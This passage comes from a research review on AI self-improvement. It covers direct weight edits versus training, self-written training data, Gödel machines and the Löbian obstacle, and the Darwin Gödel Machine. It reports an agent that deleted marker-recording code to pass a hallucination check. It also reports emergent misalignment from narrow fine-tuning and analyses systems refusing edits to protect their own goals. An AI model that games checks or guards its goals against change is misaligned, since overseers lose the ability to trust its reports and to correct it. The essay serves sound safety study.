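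### Where training overtakes direct edits

To compare the compute each method used, Yao counted one example's forward pass as one unit and its backward pass as two. On DINOv2, recalculating the last layer reached its full benefit after 256 units. Training the same layer by gradient descent overtook it at about 4,096 units, or roughly 1,400 examples seen once each, a very small training run. The 27B model that edited itself could generate up to 10,240 answers in one session, but its task was much harder and the two figures aren't directly comparable.

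The savings in time and memory also depend on the model. On DINOv2, the closed-form edit took 0.07 seconds, while five steps of training the whole network took a second and used more than six times as much memory. On Qwen3-8B, the edit took 1.0 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for five steps of low-rank training, and used only 9% less memory.

In one of Yao's comparisons, low-rank training scored higher than the last-layer edit, but both made the network worse. DINOv2 had an accuracy of 85.5% after random noise was added to every layer. Training reduced this to 70.3%, and the edit reduced it to 48.2%. At three higher noise levels, which reduced accuracy to about 5%, the edit raised it to between 15% and 20% and training raised it to between 7% and 15%, still too low to be much use in practice.

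The effects of training can also spread further than intended. Yao tried to change 32 facts in Qwen3-8B and checked related facts that should have stayed the same. Gradient-based training changed all 32 but kept only 53.1% of the related facts correct. The last-layer edit changed 87.5% of its targets and kept 90.6% of the related facts correct. A ROME-style edit fell in between.

Combining direct edits with training gave the best result. Yao damaged DINOv2 and tested it on pictures with simulated frost, which together lowered its accuracy to 5.1%. Fifty steps of low-rank training across all layers raised it only to 15.3%. Direct edits raised it to 85.3%, and ten steps of training in the repaired layer then raised it to 88.1%. Training all layers after the edits gave 82.5%, lower than the edits alone. So the program's diagnosis was useful both for finding the broken weights and for choosing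 which layer to train.

### Models that write their own training data

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested SEAL, the system from the first section that writes its own training texts. They gave a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model a passage and asked it to list the passage's implications. They trained the model on this list, then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. They used the scores to pick the best of five lists for each of 50 passages, trained the model to write more lists like these, and repeated the process once.

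The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly after it learned from one passage or from 200 together.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own list | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's own list, after practice | 47.0 | 43.8 |

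The rise from 39.7% to 47.0% is the result that matters most for recursion. Practice made the model's self-written lessons about as useful as those of GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, whereas the experiments with direct edits never showed that a model had become better at editing itself. The comparison is imperfect because practice also changed the weights of the model that learned from the lists. The benefit levelled off after two rounds, and with 200 passages practice added only 2.8 points.

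In a separate test, a 1-billion-weight Llama model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles. Practice raised its success rate from 20% to 72.5%, but settings chosen by people achieved 100%. The test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers selected because they knew the model could solve them with suitable training.

SEAL also causes forgetting. When the model learned from one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell, although it did not collapse within eight updates. *STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) uses a gate to shrink or reject updates that cause too much forgetting. A gate based on accuracy on earlier questions worked better than one based on how far the model's outputs had moved, even though the outputs moved by similar amounts under both. Training can therefore damage a model too, as direct edits can. The best fact-editing methods kept most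 of 10,000 changes, though a single fact is simpler to store than a passage.

Trying out updates takes a lot of computation. Zweiger and colleagues needed 30 to 45 seconds to train and test the model on one list. Each round of practice required 750 such trials, which took about six hours on two high-end processors. A direct edit skips the training step, but the editor still has to test the result.

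### Two readings of the comparison

Training may make direct edits unnecessary. It can change every layer in a coordinated way, build features that the network lacks, and outperform a last-layer edit after a modest number of examples. A system that could improve itself could presumably also run training, so it would have little reason to restrict itself to edits without gradients. If so, the limits on direct edits are weak evidence about the prospects for recursive self-improvement.

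The training route would be far more powerful if AI systems could also invent better training methods. Epoch AI, a research group, tested this by asking frontier models to match the gains from SDPO, a recent method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The models had never seen the paper that introduced it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The test was an early version and covered only one method. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the skills AI research requires are improving fast and getting harder to measure. The 15% figure may therefore soon be out of date.

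Direct edits could instead complement training, because they need few examples, can work where gradients are unavailable, and can repair a damaged network enough for training to succeed. Yao's results support this view for faults whose location is known. A system that trained itself could use direct edits to repair mistakes or to choose which layers to train.

The evidence better fits the second reading for repairs and the first for new abilities. Repeated improvement depends mostly on new abilities, so training looks more promising as the main route. Direct edits could still speed it up. How much depends on how often a healthy network has faults worth fixing, which experiments on deliberately damaged networks cannot measure.

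## How a system could know that an edit to itself is safe

The self-editing experiments used tests to decide which edits to keep. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a much stricter rule, under which a program may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

### Rewriting only after a proof

A Gödel machine starts with a program for dealing with the world, which may be poor, and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function u, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher tries out possible rewrites and proofs until it proves a statement of the form

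```
u(rewrite now) > u(keep the current program)
```

The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too. The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the current program might find later, so the machine accepts a small gain only if it has proved that waiting would be worse.

Some of these proofs are easy, because the machine needs to show only which side is larger. For example, doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is clearly worth the short time it takes to install. But the machine has to ignore every improvement whose benefit it can't prove, and a proof guarantees safety only as u defines it. Schmidhuber notes that if repeating one simple action forever earns the most reward, the machine may delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher.

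For a trained network, the edits that are easy to prove safe are mostly useless. For example, reordering the hidden units in an MLP block provably leaves the network's function unchanged, so it can't improve any answers. A useful edit has to change some outputs, and a proof that it is safe has to cover every possible input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, far too many to check one by one.

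The alternative is to prove a limit on how much a change can grow as it passes through the network. Suppose each layer can enlarge a difference between two hidden states by at most a factor of 1.5. A change in layer 8 of a 64-layer model passes through 56 more layers, so the proven limit on its growth is a factor of 1.5⁵⁶, or about seven billion. The real effect may be tiny, but this limit is too loose to show that.

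Even a tight limit would show only that the outputs change little. A proof that they improve would need axioms that define a good answer to every request and state how likely each request is. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions, even for changes to an AI agent's ordinary code. In their example, a new tool for a programming agent looks like an obvious improvement but may confuse the agent, depending on how its language model was trained.

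### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Even with good axioms, a problem in logic would remain, which *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls the Löbian obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives a simple version. A machine may take some action once it has proved a sentence A. It builds an assistant that reasons by the same rules, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can conclude that A is provable, but it may act only on A itself. To infer A from the fact that A is provable, it needs to know that its rules don't prove false sentences.

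Write □A for "the rules prove A". Löb's theorem states that if consistent rules strong enough for arithmetic prove □A → A, they already prove A. The machine can therefore trust the assistant only about sentences it could prove without help. The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that amounts to "if the rules prove L, then A":

```
1.  L ↔ (□L → A)        the definition of L
2.  □L → (□□L → □A)     the rules can reason about their own proofs
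3.  □L → □□L            the rules can confirm that a proof exists
4.  □L → □A             from 2 and 3
5.  □L → A              from 4 and the assumption □A → A
6.  L                   from 1 and 5
7.  □L                  because the rules have just proved L
8.  A                   from 5 and 7
```

A self-modifying machine is in the same position as the machine with the assistant. Before handing control to a successor that acts on its own proofs, it has to show that the successor's proofs are reliable. It can do this if the successor uses weaker rules, but that successor would in turn need a successor with still weaker rules. Each generation would be able to prove less than the one before, which is the opposite of what recursive self-improvement requires.

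One reply changes what counts as permission to act. Weaver replaces truth with "assertibility", which means roughly that a sentence has a perfect justification. Weaver shows that accepting "A is provable" in place of A doesn't cover every case, because the machine might know that it can prove a statement for each number separately, yet be unable to prove it for all numbers at once. Weaver's system can prove that all of its own theorems are assertible, so a machine permitted to act on assertible sentences could trust a successor with the same rules. But the system can't assume that a sentence about assertibility is either true or false. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead changes the rules for knowledge and belief so that the obstacle doesn't arise.

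The other main reply is that an agent can act on probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner that roughly trusts its future beliefs. If it learns that it will later consider a statement more than 95% likely, it considers the statement at least 95% likely now. The exceptions are paradoxes, such as a statement about the probability the reasoner will later give that same statement. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that a reasoner that weighs heuristic arguments might also be able to trust itself, but it is still unclear how such a reasoner would work.

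Demski and colleagues also prove that one kind of idealised agent, which chooses its whole plan at once to maximise expected utility, never strictly prefers to modify itself. For any plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without it, so the two are equally good if utility depends only on that behaviour. Demski and colleagues don't find this result very satisfying. It also has little bearing on self-improvement, because the agent can already work out the best plan, whereas a real network has a reason to edit itself because it can't.

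The Löbian obstacle therefore matters most for a machine that acts only on proofs. Today's networks don't work this way, and an attempt to prove something about one would fail for lack of suitable axioms long before Löb's theorem became a problem.

### Tests in place of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites a programming agent's code but not its language model's weights, replaces the proof with a test. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, and the agent studies its own failures and changes its code. The new agent then attempts a set of programming tasks, and the system adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real software projects, up from 20% for the original agent. Zhang and colleagues also ran the control that SelfWrite lacked, in which the original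 agent wrote every change. In that control, the gains tapered off quickly.

A Gödel machine's proof would also cover a rewrite's effect on all later rewrites, which an agent's own test score doesn't measure. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor, is meant to estimate some of that effect. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides the search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

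A separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how an agent can pass a test without fixing the fault it was meant to detect. The language model sometimes wrote out an imaginary use of a tool, with made-up results, instead of using the tool. The team asked the system to fix this. Their software detected the fault by marking every real tool use and looking for copies of those markers in the model's text. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage by deleting the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions not to change the markers, and the model could still invent tool results. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and found that this sort of cheating was more common when they didn't hide it.

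Anyone who read the changed code could see what that agent had done, but changes to weights are harder to review. Zhang and Li point out that SelfWrite stores each accepted edit with the short program that produced it, so that a person can inspect or undo the edit. A reader can learn from the program how the model calculated the new weights, but can't learn everything those weights will do.

Rare failures are hard to catch even with an honest test. Suppose an edit makes a model behave dangerously in one conversation in 10,000. A test of 500 conversations would miss the problem 95% of the time, and it would take about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Both figures assume that the test includes the kind of conversation that triggers the problem.

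### Conduct can change while a skill improves

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes. Some of the models then gave harmful advice and expressed hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it is the clearest evidence that narrow training can change a model's behavior broadly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it after reinforcement learning as well as ordinary fine-tuning.

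Testing the trained skill may not reveal that a model is becoming misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models mastered their training task before they became misaligned, so their task scores had mostly stopped rising by the time their behavior changed. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept more than 90% of the task performance.

In the same study, the effect appeared consistently in only two of 12 open models, though larger models tended to be affected more. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that changing the format of the training data, but not its content, could greatly reduce misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment also depended on seemingly minor features of the data. Measurements of the gradients and of the changing weights did not reliably show when a model's behaviour was about to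 shift. Misalignment is therefore less likely in any one case, but harder to predict.

All of this evidence comes from training, not from direct weight edits. The training examples were also harmful in themselves, whereas an edit to help a model finish its mathematics would not be. Researchers have tested direct edits as a remedy, but in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), three kinds of weight edit failed to remove the misalignment. The paper also warns that suppressed behaviour can reappear in response to a particular trigger, which an ordinary test might not include.

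An edit meant to fix a problem can make it worse. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* tested edits to a model that had become misaligned after training on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction for misalignment reduced the bad behaviour, but removing from the same model a direction taken from another copy, trained on insecure code, increased it. Self-editing models often try to improve themselves by removing a direction, so they could make a similar mistake.

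These studies don't show whether an edit meant to improve a skill can cause misalignment in a healthy model. SelfWrite's experiments can't settle this because Zhang and Li measured only accuracy in mathematics. The form of the edits doesn't make them safe, since *An Emergent Mirage* produced misalignment with low-rank changes of the same general type, although it used training to compute them. An edit that makes a model finish its reasoning sooner might also shorten its reasoning about whether to refuse a dangerous request.

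Developers can at least test how a model behaves as well as what it can do. *Thomson* (2026) describes rank-one edits designed to suppress misaligned behaviour while changing as little else as possible. It scores each candidate edit on how often the model misbehaves and how much its abilities have changed.

### Would a system with goals edit itself?

A system that cares about its goals has a reason to refuse edits it can't check, because an edit could change those goals, and the edited system would then use its new abilities to pursue something else. Schmidhuber's machine guards against this by changing its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

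Suppose an edit would make the system more effective by a fraction g, but has a probability p of changing its goals so much that its work becomes worthless by the original standard. The edit is worth making only if

```
(1 − p)(1 + g) > 1,   which means   p < g / (1 + g)
```

The best self-edit that Fan and colleagues report raised accuracy by 11.5% of its original value. If effectiveness is proportional to accuracy, the system should accept at most a 10% risk for that gain. For SelfWrite's total gain on held-out problems, the limit is about 2%. Both limits are lower if the changed system would work against the original goals.

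Small risks also add up over a long series of edits. If each edit has an independent 99% chance of leaving the goals intact, the goals have only a 37% chance of surviving 100 edits. A cautious system, whether its goals were good or bad, might therefore stop early even if every edit had passed its tests.

However, training a successor carries the same risk, which is probably larger if the training changes the network more. A system that wanted to protect its goals might therefore prefer making small direct edits over training a successor.

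Copies and backups reduce the risk further. The unedited system can try an edit on a copy, question the copy at length and delete it if anything seems wrong. But a backup helps only if someone notices the problem, and an edited system that judges itself may approve of its new goals. It is safer to have the original system decide whether to keep the edit, or to base that decision on a separate test.

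Small steps make each change easier to undo, but they can hide gradual drift. Suppose, as a simplification, that a system's goals are a direction in space and every edit turns them one degree the same way. Each version would be almost identical to the one before, with a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but after 90 edits the goals would be at right angles to where they started. The system should therefore compare every new version with the original as well as with its predecessor.

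The argument also assumes that the system has stable goals and acts to protect them. The self-editing experiments give little evidence of this. The 9-billion-weight model submitted its ruinous edits without believing they had helped. The 27-billion-weight model withdrew doubtful edits, but it had been instructed to. In SelfWrite, software decided whether to keep an edit.

If a system doesn't pause before editing itself, the people who run it have to build in safeguards. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving a self-improving system a part that it can't modify and that can evaluate and stop the rest. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two designs that leave less of the system fixed, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the system can modify even the procedure it uses to modify itself.
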